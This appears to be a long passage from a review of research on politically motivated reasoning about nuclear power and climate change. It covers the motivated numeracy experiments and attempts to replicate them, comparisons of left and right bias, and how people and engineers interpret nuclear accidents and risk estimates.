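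That drop in worry is a problem for the theory of identity-protective cognition, at least in its stronger form. Kahan and colleagues suggest that skilled people are better at finding evidence for their group's position and explaining away the rest. If so, the most skilled egalitarian communitarians should worry most about reactors, but they worry less than the group's other members. The theory can still hold if skill reduces worry about technology in general and group loyalty slows or speeds up the reduction. But this is a weaker claim, and it allows for education to have a large effect on people's views.

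A survey taken at a single moment can't show how education would affect the divide, because people who score well on these tests differ from other people in many ways. Men, for example, tend to do somewhat better on numeracy tests and to worry less about nuclear power. The formulas don't adjust for sex, income or age. The 0-to-10 scale also mixes factual beliefs with values.

In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, 75% of Republicans with high science knowledge favoured building more nuclear power plants, compared with 37% of those with low knowledge. On climate, Republicans who knew more science were hardly more likely to accept that humans are the main cause of warming, while Democrats who knew more were much more likely to accept it. The nuclear result may mean that knowledge reassures people, but favouring nuclear power is also the usual Republican position, and people who know more science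 may simply have a better idea of what their party thinks. The egalitarian communitarians in the 2010 survey are more informative on this point, because their lower worry about nuclear power went against their group's position.

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) looked for the same pattern in a long-running national survey, in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*. The survey did not cover nuclear power. People with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided along political lines on stem cell research, the Big Bang, evolution and climate change, and along religious lines on the first three. The researchers found little division of either kind on genetically modified food and nanotechnology. These exceptions suggest that a technical and somewhat frightening subject divides educated people only if it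 has become a mark of which side a person is on.

### A table with a tempting wrong answer

A survey also cannot show skilled people misusing their skill, and Kahan and colleagues wrote in 2012 that their explanation needed experimental testing. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, reported an experiment in which 1,111 American adults had to interpret a small table of numbers. One version concerned a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and gave participants these results from an invented study:

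| | Crime went down | Crime went up |
|---|---|---|
| Cities that banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| Cities that did not | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether cities with a ban were more likely than other cities to see crime fall or to see it rise. Crime fell in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (75%) and in 107 of the 128 without one (84%), so cities with a ban were more likely to see it rise. Participants could get this wrong by looking only at the top row, where crime fell in 223 cities with a ban and rose in 75, or only at the first column, where 223 is more than 107. Both shortcuts make the ban seem to work because they don't account for the different numbers of cities in the two groups.

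The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the same numbers favoured the ban. Others saw a table about a cream for skin rashes instead of handguns, with the headings in one order or the other. Each participant saw one of the four tables and answered nine questions that tested numeracy.

Overall, 59% of people got the table wrong. With the skin cream, numeracy helped as expected, and about three quarters of the people in the top tenth on numeracy found the right answer. With handguns, that share fell to 57%. Numeracy still helped when the right answer suited people's politics. A conservative Republican who got seven numeracy questions right was 21 points more likely than one who got three right to spot that the ban had failed. Among liberal Democrats, the same difference in numeracy came with a 32-point advantage in spotting that it had worked. When the right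 answer was unwelcome, the advantage shrank to 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, neither clearly different from zero.

People with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, and people with high numeracy were 45 points more likely. The researchers call this motivated numeracy. They suggest that everyone first tries a shortcut, and that numerate people stop there if they like the result but work out the percentages if they don't. People with low numeracy can't do that second calculation even if they want to.

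The design is ingenious because the table has a right answer whatever one believes about guns. However, the crucial 20-point difference, between 45 and 25, has a margin of error of 16 points either way. The experiment also included few highly numerate people. A tenth of the sample is about 111 people, or around fourteen from each political side for each table, so the researchers relied on a statistical model to estimate how highly numerate people behave. Surprisingly, people of average politics and numeracy did 26 points better when the right answer was that crime had risen, perhaps because many people on both sides expected a ban to fail. Expectations alone can evidently affect how carefully someone reads a table.

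### Coal-fired power stations in Australia

Nurse and Grant applied the task to climate policy in *I'll see it when I believe it* (2020), an experiment with 504 Australian adults. The invented data showed whether closing coal-fired power stations would cut local carbon dioxide emissions by 30% or more. The researchers compared supporters of the Greens, a left-wing environmental party, with supporters of One Nation, a right-wing populist party.

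In The Canberra Times' *We asked people to do climate change maths*, Nurse and Grant report that people answered a neutral version of the task correctly 48% of the time. When the data showed that closures would cut emissions substantially, 27% of One Nation supporters interpreted them correctly. Among Greens voters, 37% were correct when the data showed that closures would not cut emissions substantially. The researchers also found that, as in the American experiment, highly numerate people tended to interpret the figures in line with their attitudes.

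In a note to the paper, the researchers cite an estimate that a reliable repeat of the 2017 experiment would need at least 1,036 people, about twice as many as they had. They also found that One Nation supporters seemed to read one of the two skin cream tables in a partisan way, though skin cream is not an obviously political topic. They could not explain this and left that table out of the rest of their analysis. They say the result may be a fluke, but if so, a result on coal could be one too.

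### Attempts to repeat the result

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, listed six failures, three mixed results and only one clear success, the experiment in Australia, among independent attempts to reproduce motivated numeracy. One of the failures was an experiment on immigration by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*. They found that people reasoned less well about evidence that went against their outlook, but that the highly numerate were no more divided than anyone else.

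In a 2017 paper that called rumours of the effect's failure "greatly exaggerated", Kahan and Peters argued that a fair test needs a large, representative sample of Americans, and that the failures came from small samples of whoever was available. Their objection is reasonable, because people who volunteer for online studies are often unusually liberal and well educated, and a sample with few numerate conservatives provides little evidence about them.

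Stagnaro and his colleagues designed their study to meet it. In January 2022 they recruited 2,355 people through a panel that selects households at random, after confirming with one of the original authors that the panel was representative enough. The 2017 participants came from the polling company YouGov, whose panel members volunteer. Stagnaro's team also published their analysis plan in advance, which stops researchers from trying different calculations until one gives the result they want. Each participant saw a table with the original numbers about one of five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

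People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer agreed with their politics. Numeracy made practically no difference to this gap. Numerate people were more likely to read the table correctly, and the estimated effect of numeracy was 0.111 when the answer was welcome and 0.110 when it was unwelcome.

For gun control, the original topic, the results leaned in the opposite direction. Among people in the lower half on numeracy, a welcome answer improved accuracy by 19 points. In the upper half it made a difference of 2 points, which could easily be chance. Only the taxation results looked anything like the original ones, and that pattern was not statistically significant either. Each of the five topics had fewer than 500 participants, so the separate results are rough and the combined result is much firmer.

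The original researchers could still point out that nine years had passed, or that participants in the later study stated their opinion on the issue before seeing the table, which may have changed how they read it. But the argument about sampling no longer works. The new study provides little direct evidence about climate or nuclear power, since it included neither. Nurse and Grant's small sample is still the best evidence from this sort of task for motivated numeracy on climate, and none of these experiments used nuclear power.

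*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson, Andersson and colleagues, reports an earlier attempt that also used an advance plan as a safeguard. Stagnaro and colleagues count its result as mixed, while Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025), in *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, cite it as a failed replication.

In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Yu and Opfer (2024) gave 1,000 American adults the handgun or skin cream table. They found no motivated numeracy when they grouped people by political identity, but they did find it when they grouped people by their existing views on gun control. This suggests that prior beliefs may matter more here than loyalties. The original authors' complaint about samples applies quite well to this study, whose participants were online workers, 53% of them Democrats and 21% Republicans. The researchers also registered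 their plan only after they had collected and analysed data from 429 people.

Yu and Opfer also tried to make the arithmetic easier by drawing each group of cities as a line of the same length and colouring in the share where crime had fallen, so that participants could compare the shares by eye. Accuracy was 75% higher with the lines than with the table. About half of all answers were right, which implies that just over a third were correct with the table and nearly two thirds with the lines. The lines helped whether or not the correct answer suited a participant's politics. Some of what looks like partisan bias may therefore be ordinary difficulty with fractions, which makes it easier for people's politics to influence their answers.

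### Clear thinking and belief in climate change

Someone could carefully read a table about invented cities and still hold a partisan view of the climate. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres asked two samples of Americans, of 691 and 1,018 people, about their beliefs on seventeen disputed claims, with topics ranging from global warming and nuclear safety to evolution, vaccines and detox diets. They also gave each person a score that combined performance on questions like the one about the bat and ball, willingness to change one's mind when the evidence changes, and resistance to meaningless sentences that sound profound.

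In most cases, people with higher scores were closer to the scientific view, whatever their party. Of the 68 correlations (17 claims, two parties and two samples), 40 were positive, 22 were not clearly different from zero, and 6 were negative.

Climate change was one of the exceptions. Democrats with higher scores were more likely to accept global warming in both samples, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.40. For Republicans the correlations were −0.04 and −0.16, so scores were almost unrelated to acceptance in one sample, and higher scores went with more doubt in the other. For nuclear safety, the correlation was close to zero among Democrats in both samples. Among Republicans it was 0.19 in the first sample, where higher scorers were more likely to consider nuclear power safe, and zero in the second. Kahan and colleagues found a much stronger pattern in 2010, when more skilled people in both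 groups worried less about reactors.

Pennycook and colleagues concluded that identity-protective cognition had little support, but their test was demanding. They counted an issue in the theory's favour only if clearer thinking pushed the parties in opposite directions. On twelve of the seventeen issues, it affected one party more than the other, which can widen a gap even if neither side moves away from the science. Their standard would also exclude the 2010 results for nuclear power as support for the theory. The second sample also has a weakness, because nearly half its members failed an attention check and the researchers kept them in.

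The 2010 survey did not measure how much people knew about climate change. In two other American samples, of 305 and 537 people, highly numerate people were about four times as likely as less numerate people to have accurate knowledge and beliefs about it. More numerate people were also generally more concerned, whereas the 2010 survey found a slight negative correlation between numeracy and concern. Numerate people may learn more about the subject and take it more seriously as a result, though these surveys cannot rule out other explanations.

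Pennycook and colleagues then tested the motive directly. If clever partisans disagree more because they use their intelligence to defend their side, reminding them of their side should increase the disagreement. In the experiment, 911 people rated how much they agreed with arguments for and against human-caused climate change, from 0 to 100. Some were told to view the arguments "through a political lens" and expected questions about their party afterwards.

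Without those instructions, the results looked like Kahan's. According to the researchers' model, people who got none of the trick questions right preferred their own side's climate arguments by about 6 points, and people who got them all right preferred them by about 38. The political instructions raised the first figure to about 16 and lowered the second to about 21. An earlier version with 808 people showed the same pattern, but less clearly. Perhaps the instructions made the high scorers notice their own bias and correct for it. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a wish to defend their party produced the original gap.

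Alternatively, people who think carefully may also follow politics more closely and so know better which opinions go with which party. This could explain why the gap grows on a famous dispute like climate change but not on acupuncture. Pennycook and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure political engagement.

The effect of skill may also depend on how much people value rationality. Yilmaz and Ståhl asked 470 Americans how much they valued basing their beliefs on logic and evidence. Conservatives who did better on trick questions tended to accept mainstream science more if they valued this highly, and less if they cared less about it. If this pattern were dependable, it would suggest that skill helps people who want an accurate answer and misleads some of those who don't much mind. But in a second study of 512 people, the basic finding that skill does more for people who value rationality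 held for scepticism about alternative medicine but not for beliefs about science.

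## Whether the left and the right react alike to unwelcome science

The best-known cases of people rejecting science, such as doubts about evolution and human-caused warming, mostly involve conservatives. In *The Partisan Brain*, Nisbet, Cooper and Garrett (2015) describe two possible explanations. The intrinsic thesis is that conservatives are by temperament less open to new and unsettling information. The contextual thesis is that anyone resists science that threatens their side, and the most publicised findings of recent decades happen to threaten the right. Nuclear power helps to test these explanations because, if the contextual thesis is right, liberals should resist reassuring facts about reactors much as conservatives resist alarming facts about the climate.

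### Six pages from a science website

The researchers recruited about 1,500 American adults from an online panel and told them they were evaluating a new educational website. Each participant read a page on one of six topics, chosen at random. The researchers meant climate change and evolution to be unwelcome to conservatives, and nuclear power and fracking, which extracts gas by fracturing rock with high-pressure fluid, to be unwelcome to liberals. They included astronomy and geology for comparison because neither side objects to them.

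Everyone first answered four true-or-false questions about their topic, and the page then showed the correct answers. Ohio State University's *Both Liberals, Conservatives Can Have Science Bias* (2015), a news release, gives two of the statements, both false. One was that scientists disagree a great deal about whether humans are the main cause of climate change, and the other was that people living near nuclear plants typically receive 20% more radiation than people who do not.

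Participants then rated how angry or annoyed they felt, along with several other emotions. To measure resistance, the researchers asked whether the page was objective and whether it "tried to pressure me to think a certain way". Five more items, including "I am suspicious of the scientific community", measured trust in scientists.

Both liberals and conservatives felt more negative emotion, showed more resistance and trusted scientists less when they read the pages that challenged their side than when they read the neutral pages. But the negative emotional reaction was four times as large among conservatives, who also resisted more strongly.

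Liberals who read about climate change or evolution also trusted scientists less than liberals who read about astronomy or geology, although they presumably agreed with what they had read. Nisbet and Garrett (2015), in *Treating Science as Politics Does No One Any Favors*, suggest that heated partisan disputes reduce everyone's confidence in science. If so, liberals who read about nuclear power may have lost some of their trust because they were reminded of a political fight, rather than because they learned something unwelcome. The astronomy and geology pages were neither unwelcome nor controversial, so a comparison with them cannot separate the two causes.

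These questions also measured how people felt about a page and about scientists in general. A reader can accept a fact about radiation even if it irritates them.

### Why conservatives reacted more strongly

Nisbet attributed the difference to climate change and evolution being much bigger issues in politics and the media than nuclear power and fracking. This is plausible, and it could also explain the milder reactions to the invented nuclear engineer in 2009. But the researchers could not test it because they did not vary how heated a dispute was. The experiment counts against the idea that only conservatives resist unwelcome science. It doesn't rule out a milder version of the intrinsic thesis, in which liberals resist such science but conservatives resist it more, because that version also predicts a larger conservative reaction.

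The factor of four is also not very informative, because when the smaller reaction is close to zero, a slight error in measuring it changes the ratio a great deal. For example, a reaction of 0.4 points on some scale is four times as large as a reaction of 0.1 but only twice as large as a reaction of 0.2. The figure also combines climate change with evolution, which some conservatives reject for religious reasons, and does not compare climate change with nuclear power.

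### Are the topics a fair match?

The climate page contradicted conservative sceptics on the very point they dispute, whether people are causing the warming. The fact about radiation near power plants is much less central to the case against nuclear power. A liberal could accept that a reactor in normal operation hardly affects its neighbours and still oppose reactors because of their cost, their waste or the chance of a meltdown. A comparison of nuclear power's death rate with coal's would have been a fairer counterpart to the climate page, though it would not address objections about cost and waste.

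Liberals are also less united on nuclear power than conservatives are on climate policy. In *Science Denial Across the Political Divide*, Washburn and Skitka (2018) asked Americans about their political orientation and their views on several policies. Conservatism correlated at −0.45 with support for limits on carbon emissions, but at only 0.25 with support for government investment in nuclear energy. Political orientation therefore accounted for about 20% of the variation in views on carbon limits and about 6% on nuclear investment.

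Many liberals in the website experiment may have had nothing against nuclear power, which complicates the comparison with conservatives. If only half of them opposed it, and those people reacted as strongly as conservatives who read about climate change, the average liberal reaction would be about half the size of the conservative one. A smaller average can therefore come from a less divisive topic, even if people on both sides handle facts they dislike in the same way.

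### Sorting people by their opinions

Washburn and Skitka avoided this problem by sorting people according to their opinion on the issue itself. Their 1,169 participants included 552 liberals and 472 conservatives. Each read about an invented study and interpreted a table of its results. As in the handgun experiment, the obvious shortcut gave the wrong answer. The study concerned immigration, gun control, carbon emissions, health care, nuclear power, same-sex marriage or, as a neutral comparison, skin cream.

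Overall, 48% of people read the table correctly. The odds of a correct reading were 1.7 times as high when the correct answer suited a person's opinion and the shortcut did not (roughly 55% correct against 41%). This advantage did not depend on whether the person was liberal or conservative.

The researchers then told participants the correct interpretation and asked whether they agreed with it and trusted the people who had made it. Participants were more dismissive when it went against their opinion, and again their political orientation made no clear difference. The researchers also compared liberals with conservatives regardless of their opinions on the issue. On a six-point scale, conservatives were 0.42 points more dismissive of results that favoured the liberal position, and liberals were 0.30 points more dismissive of results that favoured the conservative one. Each figure has a margin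 of error of about 0.2, so the gap between them is too small to show that one side was more dismissive than the other.

Nuclear power was one of the exceptions. People whose opinion of nuclear investment conflicted with the correct interpretation were not clearly more dismissive of that interpretation than other participants. Washburn and Skitka note that participants held weaker opinions on nuclear power than on the other issues, which fits Nisbet's explanation. But only 159 people had the nuclear version, too few to rule out a modest effect.

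"Science denial" is also a strong term for what these participants did. The studies were invented, so no one was rejecting an established finding. People who had misread the table were considerably more likely to dismiss the correct interpretation (a correlation of 0.41), and some of them may simply have been reluctant to admit an arithmetic mistake.

### Fifty-one experiments

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) provides the largest body of evidence that the left and the right are equally biased. It combines 51 American experiments with a total of 18,815 participants. In each experiment, people judged nearly identical information that either suited or challenged their politics. Some experiments reversed the findings of a study, as Lord and his colleagues did with the death penalty. Others kept a policy the same and changed which party was said to support it.

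The researchers measured bias as the correlation between whether information suited people's politics and how favourably they judged it. The correlation averaged 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. The difference between the two sides within each experiment averaged 0.009, with a margin of error of about 0.03.

The results behind that average vary widely. In one experiment on health care, the bias was 0.45 for conservatives and 0.11 for liberals. In another, on a mixture of social policies, liberals scored 0.54 while conservatives slightly favoured information that went against them. Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true difference between the sides in any one experiment could plausibly be as large as 0.175 in either direction, or about seven tenths of the average bias. They looked for features of the experiments that would explain this variation and found none that clearly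 did.

Only 16 of the 51 experiments involved scientific information. In those, the bias was 0.26 for liberals and 0.30 for conservatives. In four experiments on environmental policy, it was 0.31 and 0.36. Both differences are too small to mean much with so few experiments. None of the 51 was about nuclear power alone, but one of them, the 2009 experiment on invented experts, included nuclear waste. When its participants were grouped by politics instead of cultural worldview, the bias was 0.31 on the left and 0.37 on the right.

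One experiment on the list comes close to comparing the two sides fairly on climate. In *Ideology, Motivated Reasoning, and Cognitive Reflection* (2013), Kahan gave people a short test of reflective thinking, with questions like the bat-and-ball problem. He told some of them that people who accept climate change do better on such tests, and others that sceptics do better. Everyone then judged whether the test was a good measure of open-mindedness. Both sides faced the same insult, so the topic could not be more threatening to one than to the other. The bias was 0.25 for liberals and 0.23 for conservatives, and neither side did better on the test itself. However, participants were judging a psychological test, so the result may not carry over to evidence about the climate.

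### The charge of false equivalence

*False Equivalence* (Baron and Jost, 2019) rejected the conclusion that the two sides are equally biased. Baron and Jost argued that most of the experimenters had not set out to compare left and right, and had chosen topics and materials that were unlikely to reveal a difference between them. A researcher who wants to demonstrate bias in general will tend to look for an issue on which both sides have strong feelings, and an average over such issues may be a poor guide to politics as a whole.

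In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), Ditto and his co-authors from the original analysis replied that two sides can care equally about an issue and still differ in how fairly they judge the evidence, but that an experiment can reveal this difference only if it gives both sides a similar motive. They also pointed out that nobody can draw up a complete list of political topics from which to take a representative sample. Both points are reasonable, but they make the average hard to interpret. Without a representative sample of topics, "equal on average" describes the 51 experiments, not liberals and conservatives in general. Finding out how the two sides react to evidence on climate and nuclear power requires experiments on those subjects.

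Baron and Jost also argued that the experiments do not show irrational bias, because people may be relying on their prior beliefs. Ditto and colleagues had tried to reduce this problem by including only experiments in which people judged the information itself, such as the quality of a study, and excluding those that measured only their general opinion afterwards. Prior beliefs should affect a person's final opinion of the death penalty, but it is less obvious that they should affect the person's view of a study's design.

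Ditto adds that when the team described results of this kind to 401 people, over 90% called them biased, whatever their politics. Their judgment is weak evidence about rationality, since most people also reason badly about mammograms. The reply is more convincing when it cites experiments whose results prior beliefs can hardly explain. In one, people watched a video of a protest, and those who opposed its cause were more likely to think the protesters were intimidating others. The bias was 0.35 for liberals and 0.38 for conservatives. The reply is less convincing when it cites an experiment in which people judged whether an ambiguous mark on a ballot should count as a vote. The bias there was only 0.04 on each side, which with 100 participants is indistinguishable from none.

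Baron and Jost argue that it makes no sense to discuss bias without a standard of accuracy. By that standard, liberals plainly do better on climate change. Ditto replies that inaccurate beliefs can come from poor information as well as poor reasoning. A conservative and a liberal could weigh evidence in the same way and reach different conclusions because they follow different news. The distinction is sound, but it also limits what the 51 experiments can show. In a laboratory, the researcher chooses what everyone reads, so the two sides could be equally biased there and still differ greatly in how often they are wrong. Nisbet similarly warned that his own study gives no support to people who deny climate change.

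### Temperament and trust

The best evidence for the intrinsic thesis comes from research on personality. On average, American conservatives score lower than liberals on openness to experience and higher on the need for order and firm answers. These traits probably affect how people handle evidence at least some of the time. They may matter more when people choose what to read than when they judge evidence a researcher gives them. But Ditto and colleagues found mixed results on that too. Some studies suggest that conservatives are more inclined to seek out information they agree with, others find no difference, and a few suggest that liberals are more inclined to do so.

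The link between personality and politics also varies between countries. In Western countries, people with a strong need for security and certainty tend to be on the right, but in formerly Communist countries they tend to be on the left. This suggests that such people favour whatever order they are used to, and conservatism alone can't explain American attitudes to climate science.

Surveys of trust in scientists give the asymmetry view some support. People often cited vaccines as a subject on which the left rejected the science, much as the right did on climate change. Hamilton, Hartter and Saito (2015) tested this in *Trust in Scientists on Climate Change and Vaccines*, using 2014 surveys in Oregon and New Hampshire. Democrats were the most likely to trust scientists on both subjects, and supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, were the least likely. Vaccines were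 therefore a bad example of liberal resistance to science. But if liberals had no particular objection to vaccines, their trust in vaccine scientists is weak evidence of how they react to findings they dislike.

Trust in science has also changed too much for a fixed temperament to explain easily. Hamilton and colleagues cite research showing that conservatives trusted science more than liberals or moderates did in 1974, but less than either group by 2010. Different people may have called themselves conservative by then, but the disputes had changed as well, and climate change had become one of the most partisan.

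The evidence that both sides judge information more favourably when it suits them is strong, because it comes from many research teams and covers a wide range of subjects. The evidence on nuclear power is thinner and rests largely on the website experiment and the study with the invented engineer. It is not known whether one side is more biased than the other about climate and nuclear power. A fair test would have to compare people who hold their opinions equally strongly, and show each side evidence that contradicts its position equally directly.

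## How supporters and opponents read nuclear accidents

When a nuclear plant breaks down and its safety systems prevent a disaster, supporters of nuclear energy can point out that the safeguards worked, while opponents can argue that the plant should never have needed them. The two sides can disagree just by giving more weight to different parts of the same report, whereas people in the experiments on the death penalty and on climate scientists rejected findings or doubted experts.

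### A breakdown that stopped short of disaster

Plous (1991), in *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, reported three studies in which supporters and opponents of a technology read the same account of a noncatastrophic breakdown. Plous predicted that reading it would make supporters feel safer and opponents less safe. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, reports that the results matched this prediction among psychology students, American officer cadets, and professional antinuclear activists. Supporters tended to notice that the safeguards had held, while opponents tended to notice that the breakdown had happened.

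The activists' reactions are informative because ignorance is a poor explanation for them. A student might misunderstand an incident report, but people who campaign on nuclear issues for a living have probably read many. However, activists hold unusually strong views. MacCoun notes that people with extreme attitudes reliably rate evidence in line with their opinions, while researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect among moderates. The average newspaper reader may therefore react much less than an activist does.

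Like critics of the death penalty experiment, MacCoun also doubted self-reported changes of opinion. Someone who reports feeling less safe after reading about a breakdown may simply have been reminded of an old worry.

The subtitle of Plous's paper is "Do Accidents Make Us Safer?", and a supporter of nuclear energy could have a good reason to say yes. Engineers repair the fault that caused a breakdown, and other plants may copy the repair. Even without any repair, the same breakdown can reasonably reassure one person and alarm another.

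### Opposite conclusions without bias

Suppose Cara and Dan both expect a certain type of reactor to break down once per 100 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Both also think the safeguards have a 90% chance of containing any breakdown. They therefore agree about the danger: 0.01 breakdowns times a 10% chance that the safeguards fail, or 0.001 disasters per reactor-year.

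Cara and Dan differ only in how much evidence they have for the breakdown rate. Cara's belief is equivalent to having seen one breakdown in 100 reactor-years, and Dan's to having seen 100 breakdowns in 10,000 reactor-years. For both, the belief about safeguards is equivalent to having seen them work in nine of ten attempts.

They then learn that these reactors have run for another 10 reactor-years and had one breakdown, which the safeguards contained. If their prior beliefs have a standard mathematical form, Bayes' rule amounts to adding the new experience to the old:

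- Cara now has 2 breakdowns in 110 reactor-years, a rate of about 0.018. Dan has 101 in 10,010, or about 0.010.
- Both now have ten successes in eleven attempts, so the chance that the safeguards fail drops from 1 in 10 to 1 in 11.
- Multiplying the two gives Cara about 0.0017 disasters per reactor-year and Dan about 0.0009.

Cara has become more worried and Dan slightly less, though both reasoned correctly from the same report. The report contained good news about safeguards but bad news about breakdowns, because one in 10 reactor-years is ten times the expected rate. Cara had little earlier evidence about breakdowns, so the bad news changed her estimate a lot. Dan had much more, so the bad news hardly changed his estimate and the good news outweighed it. With these numbers, the estimate rises for anyone whose earlier belief carries the weight of fewer than about nine past breakdowns, and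 falls for anyone whose belief carries more.

The same method shows how each of them should react to other news:

| What happens in the next 10 reactor-years | Cara's estimate of disasters per reactor-year | Dan's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before any news | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| One breakdown, contained | 0.0017 | 0.0009 |
| One breakdown, not contained | 0.0033 | 0.0018 |
| No breakdown | 0.0009 | 0.0010 |

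If a breakdown alarms Cara, quiet years should reassure her somewhat. Dan, who treats a contained breakdown as evidence that the safeguards work, should treat an uncontained one as evidence that they don't. An opponent who grows more worried with every incident and never less worried in between is not following Bayes' rule, and neither is a supporter who finds every outcome reassuring. Plous's participants reacted to only one kind of news, so it is hard to tell whether they were biased or updating normally.

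People can also agree on the probability of a disaster and still disagree about whether to call a plant unsafe. MacCoun gives a formula from decision theory for how probable a claim should be before a person accepts it. Applied to the claim that a plant is unsafe, it reads:

**threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)**

Someone who thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm should call a nuclear plant unsafe once the probability that it is unsafe reaches 10%, while someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should wait for 50%. If both put the probability at 30%, they will give opposite verdicts. As MacCoun points out, weighing the mistakes differently can justify different verdicts but not different opinions of how strong the evidence is.

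### Public opinion after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The safeguards had failed, so by the reasoning above, both supporters and opponents should have become more worried.

Latré, Perko and Thijssen (2017), in *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, analysed a Gallup poll that began ten days after the accident. Among 23,331 people in 41 countries outside Japan, 51% said they had favoured nuclear energy before the earthquake and 46.5% said they favoured it when polled. Support fell by 19 points in Iraq, 14 in China and 1 in Colombia, and was practically unchanged in Spain. The researchers left out Morocco, where support had risen by 20 points, because the result was so unlike the others.

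A fall of under five points is small for an accident that filled the news for weeks, and the true fall may have been smaller. The poll asked people about the disaster before asking them to recall their earlier opinion, and Latré and colleagues think this probably exaggerated the change.

National circumstances explained little of the difference between countries. Support fell more in countries closer to Japan, but this pattern disappeared when the researchers excluded China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. It also fell more in countries that were building reactors, but that result depended on China and Russia. Whether a country already had nuclear power made no clear difference. An earlier team using the same poll concluded that support fell more in countries further from Japan, so these results evidently depend a good deal on the statistical method. *The Fukushima accident and public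 perceptions about nuclear power around the globe*, which used opinion data from 1996 to 2016 instead of recalled opinions, also found that national factors other than a country's dependence on nuclear power explained little.

The poll is less informative about motivated reasoning. The analysis took account of age, sex, income and education, but not politics. It also sorted people into those for and against nuclear energy, so a supporter who became more enthusiastic or an opponent who became more hostile would have counted as unchanged. The polarisation Plous described could therefore have occurred without affecting the main results. Support did fall more among people with higher education, who had been more favourable beforehand, than among those with little schooling.

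*Partisan amplification of risk* (Yeo, Cacciatore and colleagues, 2014) compared nationally representative samples of American adults from before and after the accident, so it did not rely on people's memories. It treated ideology as a filter through which people perceived the news. Partisan amplification means that the size of a person's reaction depends on political outlook as well as on the accident. That fits identity-protective cognition, but it would also fit the case of Cara and Dan if liberals and conservatives began with different amounts of confidence in the industry's record.

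Nuclear power may lose more support than other energy technologies after a minor incident. *Influence of climate change and accidents on perception differs among energy technologies* measured whether support for an energy source on social media fell after incidents reported in the news. Half of the nuclear incidents had a visible effect, compared with 31% of those at hydroelectric plants, and deadly accidents involving coal or gas often had none. This could be partly because people already know coal and gas kill, so they learn less from another accident.

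### How engineers estimate the danger

Specialists also disagree about what past accidents imply. Official estimates of accident risk come from probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers list the sequences of faults that could damage a reactor, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the figures. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives an early example. In 1966, General Electric assumed that each of three safety systems would fail once in a hundred years, multiplied the three chances, and got a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year.

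Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the systems fail independently. Fukushima had 13 backup generators. If each had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing twelve in the same year would be about one in 100 billion. The tsunami disabled twelve of them at once. Modern assessments allow for external hazards. Westinghouse, for instance, included floods and earthquakes in its estimate for the AP1000, the design of the new reactors at Vogtle. But engineers still have to think of the right hazards and guess how often they occur.

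Westinghouse estimated one damaged core in about 2 million reactor-years, and the French company Areva claimed one in 1.4 million for its new design, the EPR. Raju compared such figures with the record through 2012, counting eight damaged cores in 15,247 reactor-years, or one in about 1,900. One was at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, and the other three were damaged in smaller meltdowns in France and East Germany. At Areva's rate, that much operation would have produced about 0.01 damaged cores, so the reactors that have run were far less safe than Areva claimed the EPR would be.

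The record is harder to interpret when compared with American regulators' goal of one damaged core per 10,000 reactor-years. Reactors that exactly met this goal would have had 1.5 accidents on average in the same period. Raju's list contains six accidents if Fukushima counts as one, and such reactors would have had six or more only about one time in 200. Without the three smaller meltdowns, the total is three, and they would have had three or more about one time in five. Whether the industry looks unlucky or much less safe than regulators intended therefore depends on how accidents are counted.

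Three Mile Island shows how awkward these decisions can be. Raju lists it among the accidents that released large amounts of radioactive material. Yet the containment building held most of the material that escaped from the core, and the accident rates 5 on the international seven-level scale, while Chernobyl and Fukushima both rate 7. Supporters of nuclear power see it as the standard example of safeguards working.

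### Whether old accidents are a guide to new reactors

Defenders of the official method can also object that older reactors are a poor guide to newer ones. Apostolakis, then a commissioner of the American nuclear regulator, contrasted global statistics with risk assessment in his talk *Beware of the Assumptions* (2014). The statistics count accidents to whole plants, while risk assessment uses evidence about components. A global average includes Chernobyl, which had no full containment building, even when it is used to judge plants that have one.

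Raju assumed that safety could have improved up to fifty-fold since the early commercial reactors, and still calculated the chance that Areva's figure was right as one in 100 billion at most. However, Areva's figure implies a reactor about 700 times safer than the historical average, which the fifty-fold cap nearly rules out in advance. A 700-fold improvement may well be implausible, but the accident record alone cannot rule it out for a new design.

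Other researchers share Raju's suspicion of the official figures. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all studies of the historical record have found that risk assessments greatly underestimate the danger. Because there have been so few meltdowns, some researchers also study lesser events. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) uses a database of 99 nuclear events between 1952 and 2009, compiled from archives and press reports. This gives a larger sample, but it depends on what journalists noticed.

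Downer (2014), in *In the Shadow of Tomioka*, argues that experts find reasons to treat any given accident as weak evidence about other plants. After Fukushima they blamed an extraordinary tsunami, negligent Japanese managers and regulators, or an outdated design. Downer finds none of these explanations convincing. A similar tsunami had struck the same coast in 869. Soviet experts had said that an accident like Three Mile Island could not happen in their country, and Western experts later blamed Chernobyl on Soviet practices. Anyone who says that reactors are safe from everything except what happened in Japan must assume that engineers have foreseen every other danger.

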